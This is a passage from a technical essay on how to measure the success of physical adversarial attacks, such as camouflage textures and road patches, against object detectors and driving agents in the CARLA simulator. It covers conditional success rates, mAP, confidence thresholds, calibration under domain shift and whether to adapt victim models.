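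That assumption is weaker for individual objects. Six of the 14 indeterminate conditions involve the park bench, and the car, bicycle, motorcycle and traffic light account for two each. The attack succeeded in 2 of the 4 remaining bench conditions (50%), but the rate over all ten could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. The attack succeeded in 8 of 10 bus conditions, with none excluded, so the study can't establish whether benches are harder to attack than buses. Phute and colleagues attribute the clean failures to weather and camera path, but their concentration in the bench conditions suggests that the bench or its scene also contributed.

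A cut-off of zero is also too lenient. If a victim detects the target in one clean frame out of 120, the condition stays in the study, although the attack has almost no detections to suppress. A tester could instead set a minimum clean detection rate, such as half the frames, before running any attack, because choosing it afterwards would make it easy to exclude inconvenient results. The paper should then list the excluded conditions and give both the success rate without them and the two limits.

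### Does mAP solve the problem?

Phute and colleagues report mAP under attack instead of the raw success rate, which they argue assumes perfect clean detection. Their own clean detection was imperfect in the 14 indeterminate conditions and in their comparison of published camouflage textures, where clean mAP fell to 0.89 on one camera path. They argue that mAP remains meaningful in such cases and separates the attack's effect from failures caused by the environment.

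Their objection to the raw rate is sound, and mAP does have the advantage of counting low-confidence boxes. But mAP under attack is still a measurement of the attacked frames alone. A low value may mean that the attack was strong or that the clean value was already low. Three invented conditions illustrate this, using the study's rule that success means an mAP below 0.5:

| Clean mAP | mAP under attack | Relative drop | Success under the rule? |
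|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.52 | 48% | no |
| 0.55 | 0.49 | 11% | yes |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0% | yes |

The formula counts an attack as a failure even if it nearly halves a perfect mAP. It also counts any condition with a clean mAP below 0.5 as a success unless the attack improves detection, so an attack with no effect can succeed. Excluding conditions with a clean mAP of exactly 0 removes only the most extreme of these cases. The 40 successes may include some of the rest, so the 46.5% success rate may overstate the true effect of the attacks.

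Researchers have noticed the same dependence in other robustness measures. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), which studies image classifiers, points out that accuracy under attack reflects both clean accuracy and robustness. It computes its success rate only on images the model classified correctly before the attack. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) concludes that the area under a curve of accuracy against attack strength cannot fairly compare models with different starting accuracies, because the area depends on the starting accuracy.

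Phute and colleagues report a second result that does use the clean value. The attack lowered mAP by at least 0.10 in 62 of the 86 conditions (72.1%). An absolute drop cannot exceed the clean mAP, so a condition with a clean mAP of 0.08 can never meet this criterion. A relative criterion would treat the conditions more evenly. For example, an attack could count as successful if it removes at least half of the clean mAP, provided that the clean value exceeds a minimum set in advance.

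*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) is a good example of how to report such results. It tests detectors on artificially corrupted images and requires three figures: the clean score, the mean score on corrupted images, and the ratio of the corrupted score to the clean score. The benchmark ranks models by the corrupted score, but the other two figures show whether a model ranks highly because it resists corruption or because it had a higher clean score. Subtracting the ratio from 1 gives the relative drop.

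Testers can also change the labels. For digital attacks on aerial images, *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (2023) treats the detector's own output on the clean images as the correct answer. This sets the clean AP to 100%, so objects that the detector had already missed cannot count as successes. Cao and colleagues describe the same convention for patch attacks. Under this convention, AP has much the same property as a conditional rate, but every false box in the clean output also becomes a target. If the victim labels a bus shelter as a car in the clean frame but not in the attacked one, the correction counts in the attack's favor. In a simulator, the tester can avoid this by keeping only the clean boxes that match a true object.

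### The costs of conditioning

The conditional rate's most important weakness is that it selects easy frames. The frames in which a weak victim detects the clean car usually show it close up, in good light and from a familiar angle. A stronger victim also detects the car in harder frames, where a small disturbance may be enough to hide it. Two victims with the same conditional rate may therefore have been tested on frames of different difficulty.

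In the invented example, both victims had a conditional rate of 60%. Suppose the stronger one detected the car in all 60 frames that the weaker one did, plus 35 harder ones. If the attack made it lose the car in 30 of the easy frames and 27 of the hard ones, it lost 57 of 95 in total, or 60%. But on the 60 easy frames it lost only 50%, while the weaker victim lost 60%. The equal overall rates concealed that the stronger victim was more robust on the frames both could detect. A tester who compares victims should also calculate the rate on the frames that all of them detect without the attack.

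Selection can also affect conclusions about the test conditions. In the ALLUDE study, weather made no statistically significant difference to attack success across the 86 conditions in which the detector had some success on the clean object. Phute and colleagues attribute some of the 14 exclusions to weather. They therefore claim only that effective textures are achievable in all weather conditions "as long as benign detection remains reliable". The result provides little evidence about fog thick enough to hide the object without any attack.

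Conditioning also shrinks the sample, sometimes without the reader noticing. Wang and colleagues tested their camouflage on YOLOv5 with 90 rendered images for each combination of distance and viewing sector. For the sector from 0° to 45°, they report success rates of 84.27% at a distance setting of 5 and 80.85% at 15. Among fractions with a denominator of at most 90, only 75/89 rounds to the first figure and only 38/47 to the second. The detector therefore appears to have found 89 of the 90 clean cars at the shorter distance but only 47 at the longer one, although the success rates are similar. At a setting of 20, the success rate was 100% in seven of the eight sectors and 87.5% in the other, which could be as few as 7 of 8 cars.

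A conditional rate should always be reported with its denominator, because the margin of error depends on it. For a rate of 60%, the usual 95% margin is about ±12 points with 60 frames and ±28 points with 12. The real uncertainty is larger, because frames from neighbouring camera positions look alike and attacks on them tend to succeed or fail together.

When the denominators are uneven, the overall rate also depends on how the tester combines the conditions. Suppose half of the 100 frames in the example show the car nearby and half show it far away. The weaker victim detects all 50 nearby cars in the clean frames and misses 27 of them under attack (54%). It detects only 10 of the 50 distant cars and misses 9 of those under attack (90%). Pooling the frames gives 60% (36/60), but averaging the two percentages gives 72%, because the 10 detected distant cars then carry as much weight as the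 50 nearby ones. Averaging may be the right choice if both distances matter equally on the road, but the tester has to report which method they used. *SAIPAS* (2025), a simulation study of attacks on radar target recognition, calculates a conditional rate for each class and averages the rates, so a class that the model recognises poorly counts as much as any other.

In scenes with several targets, the tester should apply the condition to each target, not to the whole image. The practical success rate that Cao and colleagues propose excludes images in which the detector finds no people, then counts an image as a success if any person has no overlapping box. With a simulator's full set of labels, an image of two pedestrians would pass this filter if the victim detected only one of them. The image would then count as a success even without an attack, because the other pedestrian has no box.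 Cao and colleagues describe using the clean detections as labels, which prevents this.

The conditional rate's last drawback is that it leaves out the gained frames. A pattern that hides a car in some views and reveals it in others is less useful to an attacker than one that only hides it. Such gains do occur. InternVL3-2B found the person in 27.6% of the 999 unaltered street photographs, or about 276, but in 305 when a plain grey patch covered part of the person. At least 29 people therefore became detectable only when partly covered. Bright camouflage could well have the same effect on a dark car on a dark road.

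Some gained frames may be noise. If the victim's confidence score for the clean car is just below the decision threshold, a tiny change in the image can push it above. The relative drop subtracts such gains from the losses, but real gains also cancel real losses, so an attack that hides the car in 20 frames and reveals it in 20 others scores zero. The tester can avoid choosing a formula by publishing the four counts for each condition, so that readers can calculate any of the rates.

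## Handling low-confidence detections

Counting kept and lost frames gives every clean detection the same weight, whether the victim model scored the car at 0.51 or 0.99. Even when the clean detection rate is 100%, the scores can be so low that almost any repainting would remove the detections.

### Confidence margin

The confidence margin is the distance between the target's clean score and the decision threshold. Raw scores are a poor scale for it, because they are squeezed together near 0 and 1. Many detectors first compute an unbounded number and then convert it into a score between 0 and 1. Log-odds undo that conversion:

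log-odds(s) = ln(s / (1 − s))

margin = log-odds(clean score) − log-odds(threshold)

At a threshold of 0.5, the log-odds of the threshold are zero, so the margin is the log-odds of the clean score. A clean score of 0.55 has a margin of ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20, and a score of 0.95 has a margin of ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. Suppose a new paint scheme lowers the log-odds by 0.5 in both cases. The detector no longer reports the car in the first case, where the score falls to 0.43, but still reports it in the second, where the score falls to 0.92.

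This is a simplification, because a real pattern affects some frames more than others, and because in detectors that multiply an objectness score by a class score, the log-odds do not match any single number inside the network. The log-odds are still a better guide than the raw difference to how fragile a detection is.

The margin between the victim's score and the detection threshold matters in a simulator because domain shift can shrink it without eliminating it. A victim that gives a car 0.95 in photographs and 0.55 in rendered frames still detects it in both. The conditional success rate excludes frames where the victim misses the clean car, but includes these fragile detections.

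### How the threshold changes the success rate

The next table gives invented scores for ten pairs of frames. The attack has the same effect on the detector in every pair, lowering the log-odds by 1.0.

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean score | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Score under attack | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.20 |

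The same 20 scores give very different results at three common thresholds:

| Threshold | Detected when clean | Detected under attack | Raw success rate | Conditional success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10 | 9 | 10% | 1/10 = 10% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 6 | 40% | 3/9 = 33% |
| 0.7 | 6 | 3 | 70% | 3/6 = 50% |

Raising the threshold only removes boxes, so it never lowers the raw rate. The conditional rate could fall because its denominator shrinks too, but here it also rises fivefold.

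Published success rates are also sensitive to the confidence threshold. *CDUPatch* (2025), which attacks detectors that use visible and infrared images, reports that its success rate rises as the threshold goes from 0.3 to 0.7, and interprets this as stronger attack effectiveness under stricter thresholds. But any attack that lowers confidence scores, even a weak one, should succeed somewhat more often as the threshold rises, so the trend is not evidence of a strong attack.

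The patch tests by Liang and colleagues illustrate how large the effect can be. For YOLO11s, an ordinary detector, the conditional rate on their validation photographs rose from 67.2% at a threshold of 0.1 to 83.8% at 0.7. For GDINO-Tiny, which detects objects named in a text prompt, the rate was 4.5% at 0.1, low enough to make the detector look almost immune to the patch, but 81.2% at 0.4. The main results use the customary threshold for each type of detector, 0.5 for YOLO11s and 0.3 for GDINO-Tiny, which give rates of 78.3% and 63.6%.

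The low attack success rate at a confidence threshold of 0.1 is partly an artefact of the scoring. Liang and colleagues count a person as found if any reported box overlaps the person enough, and a very low threshold lets in many more boxes. Under this rule, a detector that reported boxes everywhere would be impossible to attack, even though it would be useless in a car. The number of false boxes per frame should therefore appear next to the success rate at each threshold.

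### Calibration under domain shift

A detector is calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the boxes with a score of 0.8 are correct. According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detection across domains, detectors often lose calibration under domain shift. They can become overconfident or underconfident, and the error can vary by class, object size or image region. Underconfidence matters most in an attack test because it gives correct boxes low scores, leaving them close to or below the threshold.

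The usual measure is the detection expected calibration error (D-ECE). The evaluator sorts the predicted boxes into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the precision:

D-ECE = Σ (boxes in bin / all boxes) × |average confidence − precision|

For example, suppose 60 of 100 boxes have an average confidence of 0.9 and a precision of 0.8, and the other 40 have an average confidence of 0.4 and a precision of 0.6. The D-ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.14, or 14%.

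In *Multiclass Confidence and Localization Calibration for Object Detection*, Pathiraja, Gunawardhana and Khan (2023) measured this error on familiar and unfamiliar street scenes, using a version of D-ECE that also groups boxes by position and size. They trained two detectors on Sim10K, a set of 10,000 synthetic images labelled for cars, and tested them on other Sim10K images and on real photographs from Cityscapes. They did the same with detectors trained on KITTI photographs. The table gives their results for the standard versions of the detectors, in per cent, with AP at an IoU of 0.5.

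| Detector | Training images | D-ECE, same dataset | D-ECE, Cityscapes | AP, same dataset | AP, Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | Sim10K | 12.90 | 9.51 | 87.45 | 45.18 |
| Deformable DETR | Sim10K | 7.51 | 7.28 | 89.85 | 49.65 |
| FCOS | KITTI | 9.54 | 7.53 | 94.54 | 38.11 |
| Deformable DETR | KITTI | 6.31 | 12.93 | 96.76 | 29.93 |

Both detectors trained on synthetic images lost nearly half their AP on real ones, yet their calibration error (D-ECE) fell slightly. D-ECE covers only the boxes the detector returns, so missed cars do not affect it. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), a paper on detecting people in infrared drone images, lists this neglect of missed objects among the known drawbacks of evaluating detectors with D-ECE and AP.

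*Synergizing between Self-Training and Adversarial Learning for Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2021) reports a calibration error of 0.25 on Cityscapes for a detector trained on Sim10K, compared with 0.10 for one trained on Cityscapes itself. Pathiraja and colleagues' results for FCOS show almost no difference in the same comparison (9.5% and 9.4%). The two papers calculate the error differently and may not have scored the same classes, so the size of domain shift's effect on calibration remains uncertain.

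Accuracy and calibration also diverge in fog. In *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024) tested a Deformable DETR trained on Cityscapes on similar scenes with simulated fog. The localisation-recall-precision (LRP) error, which combines missed objects, false boxes and badly placed boxes, rose from 57.2 to 69.4, while the average gap between a box's confidence and its IoU fell from 20.3% to 18.5%.

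A low calibration error can't substitute for a strong clean baseline, so the tester needs the scores themselves. A detector that gives a score of 0.55 to boxes that are correct 55% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its logit margin at a threshold of 0.5 is only 0.20.

Most of these figures also describe detectors moving from synthetic to real images or between real datasets, whereas an attack test moves them from photographs to rendered frames. Lambertenghi and Stocco's YOLOv3 comparison, which found a significant difference in confidence scores, is an exception.

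*ContextShift* (2026) tests detectors on objects against altered backgrounds and plots the highest score the detector gave each object, with zero for objects that had no sufficiently overlapping box. When the background changed, some objects' scores dropped straight to zero, while objects that still had a box kept almost the same high scores rather than drifting towards the middle. Lowering the confidence threshold recovered only some of the missed objects.

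If rendering mostly causes a victim model to miss the car outright, the conditional rate already excludes most of its failures, and fragile detections will be rare. But a simulator changes the look of the car as well as its background, so the scores may also move closer to the detection threshold. A plot of the clean scores would show whether this happens in a particular test.

### What AP leaves out

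AP covers all confidence scores but does not avoid the threshold problem, because it depends only on their order. If an attack lowers every score and the correct boxes still rank above the false ones, AP does not change. In the invented example, AP is 1.0 with and without the attack, provided that no false box scores above 0.20. At a threshold of 0.5, the same attack hides the car in three of the nine frames where the victim had detected it.

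Phute and colleagues describe a drop of at least 0.10 in mAP as a measurable reduction in detection confidence. However, confidence can fall a long way with no drop in mAP, so their count of conditions with reduced confidence may leave out some in which the texture weakened the detector. AP can also fall when the attack adds false boxes, even if the victim still detects every target.

AP doesn't help in choosing a threshold either. Kuzucu and colleagues found that it was highest at a threshold of 0 for all five detectors they compared, because discarding boxes can only reduce recall. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) object that most papers on detection in bad weather report AP or mAP but not the miss rate at the deployed threshold. They cite a detector trained on one set of real driving images and tested on another. At its chosen threshold, it missed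 58.1% of objects, although only 13.2% of its boxes were wrong.

### Setting the threshold and reporting the scores

The tester should set the threshold before running the attack, using real validation photographs like those the victim would normally process. One option is the threshold with the highest F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Another is the threshold with the lowest LRP error, as Kuzucu and colleagues use. Fixing the threshold in advance prevents the tester from picking whichever one makes the attack look strongest.

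The validation images need to come from the same domain as the test images. When Kuzucu and colleagues chose thresholds on a different dataset from the one they tested on, the LRP error rose from 57.3 to 61.5 on COCO and from 57.2 to 60.3 on Cityscapes. Synthetic validation images carry a similar risk. *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026), a study of flower detection, tuned its threshold on synthetic images because labels for real ones are often unavailable, and warns that confidence distributions differ between synthetic and real images. *On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition* (2026) found that thresholds from one synthetic dataset worked reasonably well on real faces, but thresholds transferred poorly between synthetic datasets.

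When the victim misses many clean rendered cars, it's better to keep the confidence threshold used for photographs and report the low clean detection rate. Lowering the threshold until these cars are detected would tune the victim to the simulator, and the attack success rate would no longer apply to the detector as its users run it.

Each victim also needs its own threshold. In the comparison by Kuzucu and colleagues, the detector with the worst D-ECE at a threshold of 0.3 had the best at 0.7. *TRUE-Colon* (2026), a paper on detecting polyps in colonoscopy images, calls a single shared threshold "the wrong comparison". Its RT-DETR detector had a precision of 0.398 and a recall of 0.720 at a shared threshold of 0.2, compared with 0.577 and 0.651 at the detector's own threshold.

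With the threshold fixed, the tester runs the detector on the clean frames and saves each frame's best score among boxes that overlap the target well enough, or zero if there are none. The detector has to return low-scoring boxes for this to work. Taylor and colleagues, for example, keep every box scoring at least 0.001. Comparing a histogram of the saved scores for each distance or weather setting with one for matched photographs shows how much of the clean baseline is fragile. The share of frames with a margin between 0 and 1 is a useful summary.

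A mean confidence score can hide differences between frames. A mean clean score of 0.75 could come from frames that all score 0.75 or from an even mix of 0.95 and 0.55. Wu and colleagues report both the mean and the detection rate for their CARLA test, which is more informative than either figure alone. The highest "car" score averaged 0.89 on the clean car and 0.43 under attack. Even if all nine missed clean frames scored just under 0.5, the other 87 must have averaged at least 0.93. The victim model was therefore highly confident in most clean frames, though a few could have been near the threshold.

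Next, the tester calculates the paired change in score by subtracting the clean log-odds from the log-odds under attack for each pair of frames. In the first example, a fall from 0.55 to 0.43 and a fall from 0.95 to 0.92 both count as −0.5, although only one of them hides the car. The median change measures the strength of the pattern and depends much less on the threshold. It is also safer than the mean, because a score of zero has no finite log-odds. The tester should separately count pairs in which the target loses its box altogether.

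Wu and colleagues' attacked frames show why overlap matters for these scores. In some, the best box still fitted the car but had a lower score. In others, it covered only part of the car, and in the worst cases, an object in the background had the highest "car" score.

The paired change is most useful for comparing patterns on one victim, because different detectors use the scale differently. A change of −1.0 in one model may not mean the same as −1.0 in another. In the flower study, the same object could score 0.78 with one text prompt and 0.15 with another.

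Finally, the tester uses the saved scores to recalculate the clean detection rate and the success rate at several thresholds, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 0.7, without rendering anything again. The threshold chosen in advance gives the main result. Its exact value matters little if the conditional rate stays between 55% and 65% across thresholds. When the rate ranges from 5% to 80%, as it nearly did for GDINO-Tiny, readers cannot tell from a single figure how much it depends on the threshold.

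### The fixed threshold of a deployed system

One objection is that a deployed detector has a single threshold, so results at other thresholds are irrelevant. If the car's score falls from 0.55 to 0.43 and the system discards boxes below 0.5, the system misses the car, however narrow the original margin was. On this view, a fragile detection is a real vulnerability, and the tester has no reason to discount it.

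This objection holds if the victim would also give the car 0.55 on the road, in which case the result at the deployed threshold is enough. But the 0.55 comes from a rendered frame. If the same car scores 0.95 in a photograph, the same disturbance would leave it at 0.92, and the simulated success would not carry over. Using the deployed system's threshold does not correct for a difference in clean scores between rendered frames and photographs.

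The tester also rarely knows the deployed threshold. 0.5 is a convention, and the right threshold depends on how many false alarms the system can tolerate. *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems* (2026) says that most AI systems use a fixed threshold, but proposes lowering it for poor images to avoid missing objects. An attack that succeeds at 0.5 in simulated fog might fail against a system that lowers its threshold this way.

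However, lowering the threshold also produces more false boxes. Taylor and colleagues chose a threshold for YOLOv8x that kept misses within 20% on clear days, but at night the detector missed between 28% and 36% of objects. Separate night-time thresholds brought misses back to 20%, with 43 to 117 false boxes per image. Few driving systems could work with that many, so an attack success rate measured at a very low threshold may come from a detector that nobody would deploy.

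## Deciding whether to adapt the victim to the simulator

A tester whose victim misses many clean rendered cars can also change the victim itself, so that it handles simulator frames better. This usually improves the clean baseline, but the success rate then describes the changed model. The options range from no change to a model trained entirely in the simulator:

| Option | What changes | Simulator images needed | Model the result describes |
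|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the victim unchanged | Nothing | None | The photograph-trained model |
| Recompute its normalisation statistics | Stored averages inside the network | Unlabelled frames, perhaps 100 | The original weights with new averages |
| Fine-tune it | Some or all learned weights | Labelled frames, usually hundreds or more | A new model derived from the original |
| Use a victim trained in the simulator | Everything | A full training set | A model made for the simulator |

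### Leaving the victim unchanged

If the victim is left unchanged, other people can download the same weights and repeat the test. The drawback is that its baseline performance in the simulator is weak, so the conditional success rate is measured mostly on easy views.

Switching to another photograph-trained detector may solve the domain-shift problem without any retraining. In *R-PGA*, for example, GLIP scored far higher than YOLOv3 on the clean CARLA frames. The attack result would then apply to GLIP, however, and would not help someone who needs to know about YOLOv3.

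Some victim models trained on photographs also perform well on rendered objects. In *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection*, Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues (2024) trained three detectors on aerial photographs from New Zealand. According to the paper's supplement, the detectors' AP was between 80% and 96% on photographs and between 93% and 96% on rendered cars. However, only the cars were rendered. They were placed on real aerial backgrounds, then blurred and smoothed at the edges to match, so a fully rendered CARLA street is probably harder.

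### Recomputing the normalisation statistics

Many image networks contain batch normalisation, a step that keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range. Each layer produces a set of channels, and each channel records how strongly one learned feature appears at each place in the image. The network stores the mean μ and the variance σ² that each channel had during training, and uses them to rescale every new value x:

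normalised value = γ × (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Training also sets the scale γ and shift β, and the small constant ε prevents division by zero. If rendered frames have flatter textures than photographs, the activations of a channel that responds to fine detail will have a lower mean and smaller spread, so the stored statistics will no longer match them.

Suppose a channel has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0 on photographs, but 1.2 and 0.5 on rendered frames (invented figures, with γ = 1 and β = 0). A value of 1.7 is high for a rendered frame. Normalizing it with the photograph statistics gives (1.7 − 2.0)/1.0 = −0.3, while using the rendered-frame statistics gives (1.7 − 1.2)/0.5 = 1.0. Many networks then set negative values to zero, so keeping the photograph statistics would erase the feature.

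To recalibrate the victim, the tester runs it on clean simulator frames and replaces its stored batch-normalization means and variances with those measured on the frames. This needs no labels and doesn't change the learned weights. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) applied the method to image classifiers and found that it consistently made ResNet-50 models more robust to corrupted images.

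Robustness to corruption differs from robustness to attack, and recalibration could increase or decrease robustness to attack. In the example, the smaller standard deviation doubles the effect of any change in x, so a disturbance of 0.3 now moves the normalised value by 0.6. The useful signal also doubles, so the net effect is hard to predict without a test.

The frames used for recalibration should be clean, separate from the test frames, and similar to them in weather and distance. The new statistics must then stay fixed. If the tester leaves the network in training mode, the software recomputes them from every batch. The attack pattern influences the statistics for the attacked frames, so the clean and attacked runs effectively use different victims.

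Recalibration is also unavailable for some victims. Transformers commonly use layer normalisation, which computes its averages from each input and stores none from training.

### Recalibration in CARLA-GEAR

*CARLA-GEAR* (Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues, 2024; first posted in June 2022) describes a CARLA tool for testing adversarial patches and defences against them. The tool covers four tasks: semantic segmentation (assigning a class to every pixel), 2D object detection, 3D detection from a pair of cameras, and depth estimation from a single camera.

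The published datasets contain ten attack situations. In nine of them the patch is on one or two roadside billboards, and in the tenth it is on the back of a truck. For each situation, the tool produces 100 training images and 50 validation images without a patch, which an attacker can use to optimise a patch against a chosen network. Each test set has 50 images and uses either no patch, a random patch or an adversarial patch. All the test sets share a random seed, so the traffic and camera positions are the same and only the patch differs. The sets without an adversarial patch are called "clones" on the project's website.

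The group tested seven networks. They updated the batch normalisation parameters of three (DDRNet and BiSeNet for segmentation, AdaBins for depth) on 100 further CARLA images, taken from random positions in the city without any billboards. They did this because of an "unavoidable domain shift" between CARLA and the photographs in Cityscapes. "Parameters" could include γ and β as well as the means and variances, so anyone repeating this step should specify which they changed.

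The paper does not list the other four networks (Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet, Stereo R-CNN and GLPDepth) as updated. Both segmentation networks were recalibrated, but the object detectors apparently were not. If patches affect segmentation more than detection in these datasets, the difference may come partly from how the victims were prepared.

Nesti and colleagues also chose test conditions to protect the networks' baseline performance. They used Town10HD, the CARLA town with the most photorealistic models, and left out night, fog, puddles and heavy rain because these were not in the networks' training data. Of the five remaining weather settings, they chose clear noon because the networks performed slightly better in it overall. This is a reasonable way to reduce domain shift, but the results apply only to good weather.

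In their comparison of defences, they report each score relative to the same network's score with no patch and no defence, which is the same idea as the relative drop. The patch had no large effect on DDRNet in six of the ten situations. In 2D detection, mAP changed little throughout, although the predicted boxes were visibly damaged. They conclude that the field needs better metrics for such attacks.

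Even after recalibration, they list domain shift first among the paper's threats to validity. They describe a "clear domain shift" between CARLA and common real datasets, and say it raises doubts about whether the results apply to the real world. They also call for research into how well simulator results transfer as graphics improve.

### Fine-tuning on simulator frames

Fine-tuning continues the victim's training on labelled simulator frames. It can correct much more than shifted averages, because the network can learn what rendered cars look like. Some failures usually remain. In Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* (see next section), the detector misses about a fifth of the objects even without an attack.

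The CARLA-GEAR group had used fine-tuning in two earlier studies from January 2022. *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues) fine-tuned Cityscapes-trained networks on 600 images from CARLA's Town01. *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models* (Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues) extended the tests to two patches at once and reports that fine-tuning was necessary for acceptable performance on CARLA.

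Both studies use mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, IoU is the number of pixels in both the predicted and labelled regions divided by the number in either region, and mIoU is the average over the classes. The table gives the clean score and the score with one adversarial patch. The Cityscapes patch measures 150 × 300 pixels, and the CARLA patch covers a 3.75 × 7.5 metre billboard.

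| Network | Cityscapes (original weights) | CARLA scene 1 (fine-tuned) | CARLA scene 2 (fine-tuned) | CARLA scene 3 (fine-tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 0.78 → 0.58 | 0.53 → 0.48 | 0.64 → 0.61 | 0.62 → 0.59 |
| BiSeNet | 0.69 → 0.45 | 0.47 → 0.31 | 0.61 → 0.58 | 0.47 → 0.45 |
| DDRNet | 0.78 → 0.65 | 0.54 → 0.46 | 0.62 → 0.49 | 0.64 → 0.59 |

Even after fine-tuning, the clean scores in CARLA were well below those on Cityscapes. Nesti and colleagues point out that some classes cover only a few pixels in the CARLA frames and can score zero, which lowers the mean. Rossolini and colleagues count the area under the patch in CARLA but exclude it on Cityscapes. This difference affects only the patched scores, so it can't explain the low clean scores.

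The robustness ranking of the networks also changed. On Cityscapes, the patch lowered DDRNet's mIoU by 17% of its clean value and ICNet's by 26%, so DDRNet looked more robust. In CARLA, DDRNet lost more than ICNet in all three scenes, for example 21% against 5% in scene 2. The images, network weights and patch placement all differed between the two tests, so the change can't be attributed to any one of them.

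The attacks were stronger with two billboards. BiSeNet's mIoU in scene 1 fell to 0.23, compared with 0.39 when both billboards carried random patches. For the street test, the group optimised a printed poster against the original ICNet, because that model already performed well on their own photographs. The poster disturbed the area around it but not distant parts of the image. Both papers present CARLA as a step between digital images and the street, but the CARLA results come from a fine-tuned ICNet and the street results from the original.

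### Overlap between training and test assets

A simulator contains a limited stock of cars, buildings and streets, known as assets. Ten thousand fine-tuning frames may therefore show the same few cars repeatedly. A random split puts those cars in both the training and the test set, so the victim can score well by memorising them.

Training the victim on images of the test car could bias the success rate in either direction. A victim that has learned the car's exact outline may ignore its paint, so the camouflage looks weak. But if the victim has learned that this car always comes in one of a few factory colours, almost any repainting may hide the car.

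Nesti and colleagues collected their fine-tuning images at random positions in Town01 and added the attack billboards to the same town, so the networks may well have trained on buildings that later appeared in the attack frames. There is no sign that this inflated the clean scores near the billboards, since ICNet reached 0.70 on validation images from around the town but only 0.53 to 0.64 in the three attack scenes. The overlap still makes it hard to know how the fine-tuned networks would behave in an unfamiliar town.

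To keep the victim from memorising the test assets, the tester should split the data by asset instead of by frame. Neither the car that will carry the camouflage nor the test town should appear in the fine-tuning set. If the fine-tuned victim detects clean cars much better when their car models were in that set, it has probably memorised some of those models.

The tester should also run the fine-tuned victim on photographs. If it scores much lower on them than it did before fine-tuning, it has become a less useful stand-in for the original. Mixing photographs into the fine-tuning set may limit this drop.

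### Victims trained in the simulator

A victim trained only in the simulator has no domain shift there, provided that the test conditions stay close to its training conditions, but it may perform poorly on photographs. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues also trained their three detectors on 30,000 synthetic images instead of photographs. These versions had an AP above 99% on new images from the same renderer, but only 49% to 64% on photographs. An attack's success rate against such a detector is therefore weak evidence about detectors in real cars.

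The case for leaving the victim unadapted is stronger for complete driving agents, which turn camera images and other inputs into steering, throttle and braking. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them, TCP, NEAT and Rails, from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition. All three were built for the CARLA simulator, so the tester can use them as submitted.

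An agent's clean baseline is whether it completes its route without infractions, such as leaving its lane. Wong and colleagues chose a straight road and a turn in CARLA's Town 2, where TCP, NEAT and Rails all did so without an attack. They placed adversarial patches on the road to make the car stop. For TCP, they compared a patch optimised with a correction for the simulator's lighting against an uncorrected patch, random noise, and no patch. Only the corrected patch stopped the car, in all three trials. Corrected patches also stopped NEAT and Rails.

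Patches meant to steer TCP and NEAT off course changed the paths their neural networks predicted, but the agents' controllers and GPS-based rules kept the car in its lane. TCP left its lane only after Wong and colleagues switched off its rules. A success rate based on the networks' output alone would have counted the failed attacks as successes.

The study sensibly selects two locations where all three agents succeed without an attack, but it doesn't measure how often they fail without one on other routes. That rate is probably not zero, since Wong and colleagues cite earlier research in which GPS-based rules caused errors in ordinary driving. It has also become harder to look up, because the Leaderboard's historical records disappeared when it moved to a new platform in 2025.

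A tester can measure how often the agent fails without an attack by driving each route several times without a patch. Suppose the agent fails on 20% of these clean runs. If the patch has no effect and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one failure in three attacked runs is 1 − 0.8³ = 49%, but the chance that all three fail is only 0.2³ = 0.8%. One failure in three is therefore weak evidence that the patch works, while three failures are fairly strong evidence. Simulator runs with the same traffic and random seed are not independent, so the tester should vary the seed.

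The results come from agents that, as far as Wong and colleagues know, no deployed vehicle uses. But the results do show that a controller can cancel the effect of a successful attack on the network, and this finding depends less on realistic graphics than a detection rate does.

### The case for and against adaptation

The best argument for adaptation is that a real car's detector is also adapted to its surroundings. The manufacturer trains it on images of similar streets taken with the same cameras. An unmodified COCO detector has not been trained on CARLA's images, so a fine-tuned one may better represent how a well-prepared detector responds to an attack. Without an attack, an adapted victim also detects the target object in more frames, including difficult views that a weak victim misses, which gives the attack more detections to remove.

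One argument against fine-tuning the victim on simulator images is that it produces a new model whose weaknesses nobody has measured on the road. Two detectors with the same clean detection rate can respond quite differently to the same adversarial pattern. The decision to adapt therefore depends on whether adaptation improves clean detection without changing how the victim responds to attacks.

Research on related problems gives only limited guidance. *A Simulation Framework for Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2024) fine-tuned detectors on clean images and found that their performance under attack changed little in most cases. This suggests that ordinary fine-tuning need not change robustness much. But that attack interferes with the camera's electronics, so the result may not apply to attacks that use painted cars.

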